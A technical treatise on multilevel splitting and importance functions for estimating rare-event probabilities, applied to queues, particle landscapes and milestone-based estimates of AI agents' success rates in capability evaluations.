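Even a score closely related to success can do harm if it favours one route to the event over a more likely one. Splitting then copies runs on the less likely route, and most experiments give an estimate that is much too low. The clearest evidence comes from simple simulated systems, where researchers can calculate the right answer by other means.

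### Two queues in series

In the standard test case, customers pass through two queues in turn, each with its own server. The rare event is that the second queue reaches some large length before the whole system empties. Since the event depends only on the second queue, the number of customers in it seems a natural score.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues explain why this naive score fails. The second queue grows only when a customer moves over from the first, which shortens the first queue. Splitting on the naive score copies runs at that moment, so the copies tend to have few customers in the first queue. This matters most when the first queue is the bottleneck, meaning its server is the slower of the two. The second server can then normally keep up, and its queue rarely becomes long unless many customers are already waiting in the first. In the most likely route to overflow, the first queue builds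 up and then empties into the second, but the naive score does not count the build-up.

A rough calculation shows how much the chance of success can differ between states with the same naive score. Suppose customers arrive at rate 1, the servers work at rates 2 and 3, and the second queue holds 30 of the 50 customers needed. The naive score is then 30, however many customers are in the first queue. If 60 are waiting there, the second queue gains customers at rate 2 and loses them at rate 3, so its chance of growing by another 20 is about $(2/3)^{20}$, or one in 3,300. If the first queue is empty, the chance is at most about $3^{-20}$, or one in 3.5 billion.

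Garvels and colleagues calculated the success probability from every state of a similar system, in which the first queue had limited room. This gave them the exact optimal score. They compared it with the naive score by multiplying computing time in seconds by the squared relative error, so lower is better:

| First service rate | Target length | Optimal score | Naive score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
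| 2 | 50 | 6.0 | 2,800 | 467 |
| 2 | 75 | 12 | 2,700 | 225 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 35,000 | 686 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.3 | 150 | 115 |
| 3 | 75 | 2.5 | 23,000 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1,900 | 317 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.35 | 21 | 60 |
| 4 | 75 | 1.0 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.4 | 78 | 33 |

The probabilities fall with the target length at a rate that implies an arrival rate of 1 and a second service rate of 3, so the first queue is the bottleneck only in the top three rows. In the first row, reaching a relative error of 10% takes ten minutes of computing with the optimal score and more than three days with the naive one. In the fifth row, it takes four minutes with the optimal score and 27 days with the naive one.

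The paper describes the gain as typically between 2 and 200, but six of the nine ratios are above 200. Individual ratios are not very reliable, because the error of the naive score is hard to estimate. In the last row, the naive estimate was 13% below the other estimate, although its reported relative error was 4%. The reported error is probably too small, so the true ratio is probably larger than 33.

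L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested a case in which the second queue is the bottleneck, with service rates of 4 and 2 and a target length of 30. One of their scores, based on the smallest number of arrivals and transfers still needed to reach the target, reduced the variance per run from $1.3\times10^{-9}$ without splitting to $1.1\times10^{-16}$. "Per run" means multiplied by the number of runs at each level, so the comparison leaves out the extra work of simulating many levels. Even so, a relative error of 10% would take about 6,500 runs per level, compared with 77 billion plain runs. The naive score had a significantly higher variance, and a score based mainly on the total number of customers in both queues did slightly better than the one based on arrivals and transfers.

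### Two routes across a landscape

Bréhier and colleagues studied a particle that moves randomly over a landscape with two deep wells. It starts at the edge of the left well, and the rare event is that it reaches the right well before falling back. It can cross by a lower route, over a single ridge, or by an upper route, through a third, shallower well. Lowering the temperature weakens the random motion and makes a crossing rarer.

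The experiment used adaptive splitting with 100 runs at a time and three scores: the distance from the left well, the closeness to the right well, and the horizontal position. The estimate is unbiased with all three. At three temperatures, where the probability of crossing ranged from about $2\times10^{-9}$ down to $6\times10^{-11}$, the confidence intervals for the three scores eventually overlapped, though this could take millions of repetitions of the whole experiment. At the lowest temperature tested, they still did not overlap after six million.

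The two routes explain the difficulty. These are the results for two of the scores at the temperature where the probability is about $6\times10^{-11}$:

| | Distance from left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a nonzero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Share of these with successes only by the upper route | 51% | 0.04% |
| Their average estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share with successes only by the lower route | 48% | 99% |
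| Their average estimate | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average of all experiments | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

About three quarters of the true probability belongs to the upper route. But a particle on that route first has to climb a long way while moving only a little to the right. Its horizontal score stays low during the climb, so the algorithm discards it in favour of particles on the lower route.

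An unbiased method can look biased when its average depends on rare results that most samples do not contain. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". With the horizontal score, only about one experiment in 2,700 has all its successes on the upper route. Someone who repeats the experiment 1,000 times has a 69% chance of seeing no such result, and in that case the expected average is about $1.7\times10^{-11}$, just over a quarter of the true value. The confidence interval does not correct for this, because its width is calculated from the same sample. If one such result occurs, it raises the average of the 1,000 experiments to about two and a half times the true value.

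The widths of their confidence intervals imply a relative variance of about 1,200 for a single experiment with the distance score and about 500,000 with the horizontal score. The second figure may well be too low, since it depends on a few very large estimates. An ideal score would give a relative variance of 0.27, and plain repetition with the same number of runs, about 2,450, would give 6.6 million. So even the horizontal score is better than no splitting here, but the distance score's variance is still thousands of times the ideal.

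A second landscape suggests that the large fluctuations come from having two routes, not from the rarity of the event. Bréhier and colleagues could adjust this landscape to have one route or two. With one route, the estimates fluctuated by similar amounts under all four scores. With two, they fluctuated far more under the horizontal position than under the other three scores, although the probability of crossing was about the same as with one route. The two routes were mirror images, and the horizontal position was the only score that differed between them.

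Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, compared the horizontal position and the exact success probability as scores on almost the same landscape as the first. They obtained the exact probability by solving a differential equation numerically, which is feasible in two dimensions. At high temperatures most crossings take the lower route because it is shorter, and at low temperatures most take the upper route because its highest barrier is lower. With the exact probability as the score, the variance stayed close to its theoretical minimum throughout. With the horizontal position, it was far above the minimum and peaked near the temperature where the preferred route changes. Below that temperature the algorithm rarely found the upper route, and its estimates became wrong by more than a factor of ten. The error grew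 almost as fast as if the algorithm had measured only the lower route.

This does not contradict the proof that the estimate is unbiased. Rolland and Simonnet averaged the number of rounds, which reflects the logarithm of a typical estimate, not the average estimate. But most experimenters will get a typical estimate. The successful runs were also too short to be representative, because crossings by the upper route spend a long time in the shallow well. The transcripts of an agent's successful runs could similarly mislead an evaluator who wants to learn how the agent succeeds.

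A score can favour the wrong side even when the state is a single number. *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets* (Wadman, Crommelin and Frank, 2014) reports an experiment in which a process starts at −2 and succeeds if it reaches −6 or 4 within a time limit. The target at −6 is nearer, but a force pulls the process back towards −2. To reach 4 it must cross a ridge at 0, after which the force pulls it towards 2, close to the target. Success on the right is about 1,400 times as likely as on the left. The score was the closeness to either target, as a fraction of the starting distance. Of the 100 runs that reached the first level, 67 were on the left. Eight were on the left at the second level, and none at the third.

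To fix this, they estimate the two probabilities in separate simulations, each with its own score, and add them. The second simulation drops any run that reaches the first target, so that no run is counted twice. In their hardest case, the relative variance was 1.42 with the single score, and the separate results imply about 0.05 for the sum. The method could also suit an agent task with two recognisably different solutions, but the evaluator has to know about both in advance.

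### Making the levels agree with the likely path

Large-deviations theory describes how quickly the probability of an event falls as a problem is scaled up, for instance as the target length $n$ of a queue increases. The probability is roughly $e^{-nW}$, where $W$ is the decay rate for the most likely path to the event. Other paths are exponentially less likely, so when the event happens, it nearly always happens along that path. *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that the levels must be consistent with this path. Ideally, the most likely path to an intermediate level is also the beginning of the most likely path to the event.

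The naive queue score fails this test. With an arrival rate of 1, service rates of 2 and 3, and unlimited room, the first queue has usually just emptied when the second reaches 25 customers. On the most likely path to 50, however, the first queue still holds about 12 customers at that point. Most of the runs copied at 25 under the naive score therefore have too few customers in the first queue to be on that path.

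The levels must be consistent with the path, but that is not enough for splitting to reach the best possible rate. Glasserman and colleagues found that splitting often falls short even when the levels are well chosen. Dean and Dupuis give a more precise requirement, the subsolution condition, under which a move gets no more credit than its difficulty justifies.

To state it exactly, let $V(x)$ be the score that a run in state $x$ still has to gain before it reaches the event. Put the levels $\Delta/n$ apart and let each split make $c$ copies on average. Let $J(x,y)$ be the lowest cost of moving from $x$ to $y$, so that a run makes this move with probability of about $e^{-nJ(x,y)}$. On the way it passes $n(V(x)-V(y))/\Delta$ levels, and if all its copies survived, their number would be

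$$c^{\,n(V(x)-V(y))/\Delta}=e^{\,n(\bar W(x)-\bar W(y))},\qquad \bar W(x)=\frac{\ln c}{\Delta}\,V(x).$$

Multiplying by the probability of the move gives the expected number of copies that arrive at $y$. This number does not grow exponentially with $n$ if

$$\bar W(x)-\bar W(y)\le J(x,y).$$

The function $\bar W$ is a subsolution if this inequality holds for all pairs of states outside the event and the failure set, and if $\bar W\le 0$ on the event. If the inequality fails for a move from the starting state, the total number of copies grows exponentially.

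Dean and Dupuis also show how giving too little credit increases the relative variance. For a subsolution $\bar W$, and with equal weights for all copies, the mean square of the estimate falls like $e^{-n(W+\bar W)}$, with both functions evaluated at the starting state. The best possible rate is $e^{-2nW}$, so the relative variance grows roughly like $e^{n(W-\bar W)}$. The ideal subsolution equals $W$ at the starting state but need not equal it anywhere else, which makes it much easier to find than the success probability from every state.

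With service rates of 2 and 3, the probability of overflow falls like $3^{-n}$, so under the naive queue score $\bar W$ equals $W$ at the start if each new customer in the second queue triples the number of copies. But when the first queue is long, another customer in the second lowers the probability only by a factor of 1.5, so three copies are too many. With 1.5 copies the condition holds, but the relative variance grows like $2^n$. This is slower than the $3^n$ of plain repetition, but still far too fast for a queue of 50. The naive score probably did less badly in the experiments of Garvels and colleagues because the first queue had limited room, so the entrance states differed less.

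Dean and Dupuis use the condition to explain another failure. The rare event is both queues exceeding $n$ at the same time, and earlier work used the length of the shorter queue as the score. This score performed very poorly, even though its levels appear to follow the likely path. With service rates of 3 and 2, the second queue grows by itself whenever the first is long, but the score counts each new customer as a sixfold fall in probability. Dean and Dupuis replaced it with $x_1\ln 3+x_2\ln 2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two queue lengths. For $n=30$, 20,000 repetitions gave an estimate of $2.66\times10^{-23}$ with a standard error of about 2%, compared with a true value of $2.64\times10^{-23}$.

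Giving slightly too little credit can even help. For two queues that share one buffer of 50 places, multiplying the optimal $\bar W$ by 0.93 reduced the computing time from 95 to 11 seconds and raised the relative error from about 5% to 8%, so time multiplied by squared error fell by a factor of more than three. *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* constructs an efficient splitting scheme from the large-deviations analysis alone, whereas importance sampling sometimes needs further corrections.

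Nobody can write down $J$ for an agent that edits software, but the inequality still helps identify harmful scores. A score that awards many points for easy, repetitive work will overrate the runs that do it. Fixed effort and adaptive splitting limit the number of copies, but the overrated runs still displace better ones, as they did on the landscape with two routes.

### Warning signs

When different scores give confidence intervals that do not overlap, Bréhier and colleagues recommend adding repetitions until the intervals overlap. The scores should be of different kinds. On their first landscape, closeness to the right well and horizontal position behaved in much the same way, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that the estimates were correct.

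Sudden jumps in the running average are another sign of trouble. They occur when an experiment finds a neglected route and returns a huge estimate, which also widens the confidence interval. A simple check is to calculate the share of the total that comes from the largest results. With the horizontal score, 100 of the six million experiments supplied about three quarters of the total, while with the distance score, the largest 1,000 supplied about a quarter.

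It also helps to count how many of the original runs have descendants among the successes. Bréhier and colleagues show an experiment that started with 20 runs, only two of which had such descendants. A low count doesn't prove that the score is bad, because it can occur even under ideal conditions. When adaptive splitting discards one of its $N$ runs at a time under those conditions, about $N/(1-\ln P)$ of the original runs have surviving descendants, which is only four for $N$ = 100 and $P=6\times10^{-11}$. If the average count over repeated experiments is well below the formula's value, the score is probably poor. Even four ancestors are too few to represent two routes in the right proportions, so the experimenter needs either more runs per experiment or many repetitions.

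If the experimenter can tell the routes apart, the mix of routes at each level is more informative. With a good score, this mix should change little from one level to the next. In Wadman and colleagues' experiment, the share of runs on the left fell from 67% to 8% to zero.

Wadman and colleagues also compared the variance between repeated experiments with a theoretical bound that holds under the equal-chance rule. With their single score, the variance exceeded the bound by a factor of two in the easiest case and 15 in the hardest. For fixed effort, the variance can be compared with the formula for independent stages instead. A variance within either limit does not prove that the score is good, because the repetitions may all have missed the same route.

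The share of experiments that return zero is a poor guide to a score's quality. The distance score was much better than the horizontal score, but it returned zero more often. It did so in 38% of experiments, compared with 8% for the horizontal score, because particles on the upper route often got stuck in the shallow well.

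## Hand-written milestones as levels for agent tasks

Evaluators often measure an AI agent's progress by milestones, which are subtasks they choose before the first run. The number of milestones passed can serve as an importance function, with a level at each milestone. This function works well if no run can succeed without passing every milestone, if the pass rates are similar, and if runs that have just passed the same milestone are about equally likely to succeed. In published evaluations, the pass rates are often similar enough, but agents frequently succeed without passing every milestone, and two runs at the same milestone can have very different chances of success.

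### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested whether language models could carry out tasks that would help them spread without human support. One task was to create a Bitcoin wallet, and its three milestones were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. When no complete run succeeded, the evaluators tested each milestone separately. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the evaluators ran the agent ten times at each milestone, starting from a state in which all earlier milestones were complete. They gave each pass rate a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updated it with the ten results. The updated distributions give a probability distribution for the product of the pass rates, and the published bound is the value that this product exceeds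 with probability 2.5%.

The method resembles fixed-effort splitting with ten runs per level, except that a person prepares the starting states. The product of the pass rates equals $P$ only if every successful run passes the milestones in the set order, and if the agent is as likely to reach the next milestone from a prepared state as it is, on average, from the states it reaches itself.

The remedy for a badly chosen milestone depends on whether it adds variance or bias. Uneven pass rates and mixed entrance states increase the variance of the estimate, which more runs reduce. If milestones can be skipped or prepared states are unrepresentative, the estimate is biased, and more runs narrow the error bars without removing the bias.

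### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* tested the method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure the full success rate directly. The tasks involved terminal commands, short Python programs, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four. For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. They continued each later run from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, with as many messages left as that run had, instead of preparing states.

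They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict rule required the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. The lenient rule required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Success, strict | Milestone estimate | Upper 97.5% limit | Success, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program edits | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Debugging | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
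| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |

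Under the strict rule, the measured rate fell within the interval around the milestone estimate for nine of the ten tasks. This rule makes every milestone necessary by definition, so the agreement confirms only that multiplying the pass rates works when its assumptions hold. Under the lenient rule, the measured rate was above the estimate for all ten tasks and above the interval for seven.

Both rules were applied to the same runs, so the difference between their counts is the number of successful runs that missed a milestone or took one out of order. Across the ten tasks, this was 121 of 582 successes, or 21%. In the scavenger hunt, where each text file holds a puzzle that leads to the next file, it was 33 of 79. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, so the share would probably be higher for less orderly tasks.

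Nine of the ten tasks had a success rate of at least 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare successes. When an agent almost never completes the prescribed steps, a larger share of its successes may come by other routes. In the one difficult task, two of the three successes missed a milestone, but three successes are too few to support a general conclusion.

### When a successful run skips a milestone

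Some milestones impose an order that the task does not require. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to sign up for an online service and then install software, although it could have installed the software first. In the ten-task experiment, one intermediate question had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier step still had a one in 12 chance of guessing correctly. In another task, the researchers expected an intermediate speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Agents also sometimes complete a step but forget to submit the result.

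An agent can also skip milestones by remembering the answer. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) divide reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a compiled program does, into eight stages. The last is to produce the hidden string, or flag, that solves the challenge. They found that models could state the flags of some public challenges from the description alone, so an agent can succeed without passing any of the first seven stages. They found hardly any such recall on a second set of challenges, so evaluators have to check for it on each benchmark.

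Skipping seems to be rarer when each stage adds something the finished product needs. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to build 73 software features in two to ten stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The agent failed at least one stage in 525 runs, and 14 of these runs still passed the final tests of the whole feature. Those 14 runs were about 7% of all successes.

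Let $s$ be the share of successful runs that do not pass every milestone in order. The milestone method then converges to $(1-s)P$, even with unlimited runs and representative starting states. An $s$ of 20% hardly matters to an evaluator who needs $P$ only to within a factor of two. But this error always makes the estimate too low, which is a problem when the evaluator needs an upper bound on a dangerous capability.

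Splitting does not require the milestones to be necessary for completing the task. The evaluator can score each state by the highest milestone passed and reserve the top score for completing the task. A run that completes the task by another route then counts as having reached all the remaining levels, so the estimate is unbiased. The evaluator must also let a run continue after it fails a milestone's check, because it may still succeed. In the ten-task experiment, each milestone run stopped when the agent submitted an answer, so a wrong intermediate answer ended the run.

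The correction replaces bias with variance. Suppose 10% of runs pass a task's only intermediate milestone and 5% of those go on to finish, while 0.5% of the other runs finish without it. The true $P$ is 0.95%, but the milestone method estimates 0.5%. With the corrected score, an experiment with 100 runs from the start has a 64% chance of containing no success by the second route. Estimates from such experiments will average about 0.5%, and estimates from the other 36% will average above 0.95%. The evaluator needs a level on the second route to estimate its contribution efficiently.

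Choosing a better milestone often solves the problem. If the agent can install the software and sign up for the service in either order, every successful run still reaches a level that requires both. Successful runs from an easier version of the task, or from a stronger agent, can show which milestones are skippable, but a few runs are not enough. If ten successful runs all pass every milestone, the share of successful runs that skip one could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

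### The outlier with seven poor solutions

The exception under the strict rule was the task in which the agent had to edit a program, run it, and edit it again in response to the output. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. The milestone estimate of 0.1% implies that at most two of the 100 restarts from these seven states passed. The estimate's upper limit was 0.3%, below the measured success rate of 1%. When the researchers instead restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution to the first, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

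Dividing these figures by the 7% pass rate of the first milestone gives the chance of passing the second. This was about 60% from the human-written solution, at most 2% from the agent's seven solutions, and about 14% in complete runs. Restarting therefore gave an estimate ten times too low from the agent's own work and more than four times too high from the human-written solution.

The researchers thought that the seven poor solutions had probably lowered the success rate at the second stage. To cause a discrepancy, the seven must have been worse than the agent's usual passing solutions, because the agent also has to build on its own poor solutions in complete runs. This can easily happen with so few. If a quarter of all passing solutions were as good as the human-written one and the rest had no chance of reaching the second milestone, the average chance of reaching it would be 15%, and the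 chance that none of the seven was good would be 13%. As in the example of careful and sloppy arrivals, the interval is too narrow because it treats the 100 restarts as independent.

The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The measured 1% is one success in 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success would still be 26%. The contrast between 60% and 2% is much stronger evidence. Both describe the same agent at the same milestone, and they differ by a factor of at least 30.

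Larger coding tasks show similar differences. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that can take an agent hours. The agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. A score that counts all passed steps would rank a run that failed the second step and passed the next five above a run that has passed its first three, though only the second run can still solve the task. The score should therefore count only the steps passed before the first failure.

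Even then, a weak check can pass a flawed run. In one of their tasks, an agent had to write a program that lays out web pages. Its program passed all the public tests but gave floats, a kind of page element, the wrong size. Two of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. A milestone based only on the public tests would have let this run enter the level along with correct ones.

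### Starting from prepared states

Human-written starting states avoid the shortage of entrance states but introduce a bias that is hard to predict. In early trials for the ten-task experiment, they made the estimates too high in some cases and too low in others. A clean, correct program is easier to extend than a muddled one, but an agent may struggle with code it did not write or plan.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared two starting points for agents on 100 chains of related bugs in Python projects, with about three bugs per chain. The agent began each bug either with the official fixes for all earlier bugs in place or with its own code from those bugs. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, the success rate per bug was 58.9% with the official fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own code.

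This drop greatly overstates the bias for a milestone estimate. The 36.5% includes attempts that follow a failed fix, whereas the milestone method needs only the chance of passing after earlier passes. A better comparison is how often the agent fixed every bug in a chain, which was 20.0% when it started each bug from the official code and 17.0% when it worked on its own code. If the separate attempts at the bugs in a chain are independent, the milestone estimate would also average 20.0%, so the prepared states inflate it by a factor of only about 1.2. Using the 36.5% would cause a larger error in the other direction, since three steps at that rate would all succeed only about 5% of the time.

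*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking such predictions against complete runs. The evaluator multiplies the pass rates from prepared states, divides the product by the measured success rate of complete runs, and takes the natural logarithm. In the paper's example, an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when they are tested separately, which predicts that it will make all four in 41% of complete runs. If only 10% of complete runs succeed, the prediction is about four times too high and the logarithm is 1.41. The result does not identify the cause, which could be the agent's own earlier edits, a long and distracting conversation, or a poor choice of starting states.

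They also point out that the prepared states may not fit together. An agent can solve the first stage in a valid way that leads to a different second stage from the one in the official solution. The pass rates then describe parts of different runs, and their product need not be the probability of anything. They cite *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 software milestones. When agents attempted each milestone separately from an official snapshot, average scores were about 80% or higher, but the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. An average over separate milestones does not by itself predict the result for a whole sequence.

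The check needs a reasonable number of complete successes, so it is impractical when $P$ is very small. An evaluator can run it on easier tasks of the same type, but must then assume that the bias is similar on the hard task.

It is safer to save the agent's own states and restart from them. The computer-use system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) does this at each milestone, restoring both the workspace and the agent's context for further attempts. The system uses the restarts to collect successful runs and offers extra guidance on operations the agent has not yet managed, so, like SPROUT's search, it does not estimate $P$.

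### How uneven the pass rates are

A few evaluations from 2026 report enough about intermediate progress for a rough calculation. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time. When they passed a stage, they passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time. Zeng and colleagues divide each task into fifths and report the share of runs that have passed every step so far. Across all models, this share falls from 34.9% in the first fifth to 9.0% in the last.

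*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 agent configurations on 120 tasks at each of five levels. In its second trial, the median pass rate was 62.5% at the first level. For tasks that had cleared all earlier levels, the median rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. In *HospitalBench* (2026), which sets chains of hospital chores, all 15 runs got past the first subtask, on which the agents had guidance, and 8, 4, 2 and 2 were still going after the next four. Progress was less even on a robot block-sorting task that *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored with a trained model. A control program called π0 got three quarters of the way in 40% of runs but almost never finished.

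The last column below gives the first-order variance with equal numbers of runs at each level, divided by the lowest possible variance for the same $P$ and number of levels. Where intermediate pass rates are unknown, the calculation sets them equal, which gives the lowest variance consistent with the reported figures.

| Evaluation | Pass rates | Variance relative to equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, a four-stage task | 63%, then three at 70% | 1.00 |
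| *Continual Learning Exam* | 63%, then 55% rising to 80% | below 1.05 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 55%, then four at 77% | 1.04 |
| Zeng and colleagues, all models | 35%, then four at 71% | 1.12 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Grok 4.7 | 13%, then four at 57% | 1.43 |
| *HospitalBench* | 100%, 53%, 50%, 50%, 100% | 1.16 |
| *PRM-as-a-Judge*, if 1% of runs finish | three at 74%, then 2.5% | 4.6 |

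Except in the robot task, equal pass rates would save less than a third of the runs, and usually far less. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the penalty for unequal pass rates is larger with the weaker model, because most of its runs fail in the first fifth. Splitting is most useful when success is rare, so results for strong agents may give too favourable an impression.

The figures also combine different tasks, which can hide unevenness within each one. Suppose one task has pass rates of 10% and 90%, and another has 90% and 10%. The variance for each is 1.95 times the minimum, but the combined rates are 50% and 18%, which would give a ratio of only 1.19. Combining tasks can also make rates rise along a sequence. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that its later rates cover an increasingly favourable subset of tasks, since the hard ones have already dropped out. Some late rates also rest on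 very few cases. One configuration's 100% at the final level came from two tasks, and the last two rates in *HospitalBench* came from four runs and two runs respectively.

Many evaluations report only the average number of steps completed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The seven failed attempts could all have stopped at the same step or at seven different steps. The sum of $(1-p_k)/p_k$ over the steps would be 2.33 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, so the variance could differ by a factor of 1.75. To plan a splitting experiment, an evaluator needs to know how many runs reached each milestone and how many passed it.

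### When every run fails

Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the published upper bound on the probability that a complete trial would succeed was below one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a clean sheet, and ask what it implies about an agent that can make many attempts, each at a single milestone.

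If each pass probability were 8.8%, all forty runs would fail with probability 2.5%. At 97.5% confidence, the largest possible product of the four probabilities is therefore $0.088^4$, or about one in 16,600. The number of attempts this makes safe depends on what a failure costs the agent:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row. In $B$ attempts there are $B-3$ places where such a sequence could end, so the chance of completion is at most $(B-3)\times0.088^4$. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.
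- If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four passes need not be consecutive. The chance of completion is then below 1% for only 10 attempts.

Coding agents can usually keep their files after a failed test and try again, so the limit of 10 is often more relevant. The gap widens as the number of allowed attempts grows. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures reset progress, and about 16 million if they do not.

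If the agent keeps all its progress, the equal division of tests described earlier is best for any budget, apart from rounding. If failures erase some progress, equal division is best only in the limit of rare success, and the best share changes gradually between the parts of the task that the agent would rarely complete within its budget and those it would almost certainly complete. For example, suppose a failure in a group of three milestones sends the agent back to the start of the group, while a fourth milestone stands alone. If the budget allows about two expected passes of the fourth, it should get roughly half as many tests as each of the others.

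The guarantee depends on conditions that the tests cannot check. The agent must pass the milestones in order with no other route, and every attempt must count towards the budget. The agent's chance of passing the next milestone must also be no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Skippable milestones break the first condition. The last condition is also doubtful, because Jin and colleagues found that some models completed more chains on their own code than from the official fixes. They explain that a correct earlier fix can leave behind context that helps with the next bug.

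Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with an example why an average pass rate is not enough. Suppose a hidden factor, such as whether the agent recognises a particular file format, is favourable with probability $r$. The agent passes both of two milestones when the factor is favourable and neither when it is not. Tested separately, each milestone has a pass rate of $r$, so multiplying the rates gives a combined chance of $r^2$, but the true chance is $r$. If $r$ is 1%, the milestone method underestimates the risk by a factor of 100.

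Genuine splitting gives the right answer here if the saved state includes the hidden factor. Every run that passes the first milestone has the favourable value of that factor, so its restarts always pass the second.

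## Learning the importance function from simulated runs

An importance function has to rank states roughly by $q$, the probability of success, but designers seldom know a system well enough to write one by hand. They can estimate $q$ from simulated runs or derive a substitute from a formal model. Few runs succeed at first, so the main problem is learning about the last part of the path to success. In tests on queues and physical systems, some estimated functions were nearly ideal, while others needed more than 30 times as much computing as the exact function.

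### Estimates region by region

The simplest approach groups similar states into regions and estimates one value of $q$ for each. Booth and Hendricks applied this idea to particle transport in 1984. The estimate for a region is the share of runs visiting it that reach the event.

As Pigeon and colleagues note, counting outcomes directly takes a number of trials that grows like $1/q$, but no single run has to go all the way. Suppose one run in ten from region A reaches region B, one in ten from B reaches C, and one in ten from C reaches the event. A few hundred short runs from each region are enough to show that $q$ is about 0.001 in A, 0.01 in B and 0.1 in C. In general, if $\hat r_{ij}$ is the share of runs leaving region $i$ that enter region $j$ next, the estimates solve

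$$\hat q_i=\sum_j \hat r_{ij}\,\hat q_j,$$

with $\hat q=1$ for the event and $\hat q=0$ for failure.

The experimenter needs states from C to start runs there, so the procedure has to be iterative. A splitting experiment with a rough score brings some runs to the higher regions, their results improve the estimates, and the next experiment uses the improved estimates as its score. The weak point is the grouping, because if a region contains both careful and sloppy work, its estimate is an average that is wrong for both.

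### Running the simulation backwards

Another way to find out about the last part of the path is to start there. Let $r(x,y)$ be the probability that the system steps from $x$ to $y$, and $\pi(x)$ the share of time it spends in $x$ in the long run. The same system viewed backwards in time steps from $y$ to $x$ with probability

$$r^*(y,x)=\frac{\pi(x)\,r(x,y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a path from $x$ to a state $b$ in the event, the intermediate values of $\pi$ cancel, so the forward path is $\pi(b)/\pi(x)$ times as likely as the backward one. Garvels and colleagues start reversed runs in the event and record this ratio for each run that reaches $x$ before it fails or returns to the event. They count other runs as zero and use the average over all runs to estimate $q(x)$.

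The reversed runs should start from the states where ordinary runs first enter the event, in the same proportions, but nobody knows these proportions beforehand. Garvels and colleagues instead use the long-run shares of the states on the event's border, and also suggest collecting a few entrance states with any splitting method, even an inefficient one. Either choice could bias a direct estimate of $P$, so they use the reversed runs only to build the score.

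They tested it on the two queues in series for which they had computed the exact score. Efficiency is again computing time multiplied by squared relative error, so lower is better:

| First service rate | Target length | Estimated score | Estimated relative to exact | Naive relative to estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 190 |
| 2 | 75 | 400 | 33 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 70 |
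| 3 | 50 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 56 |
| 3 | 75 | 20 | 8 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 100 | 140 | 23 | 14 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 7.8 | 8 | 58 |
| 4 | 100 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

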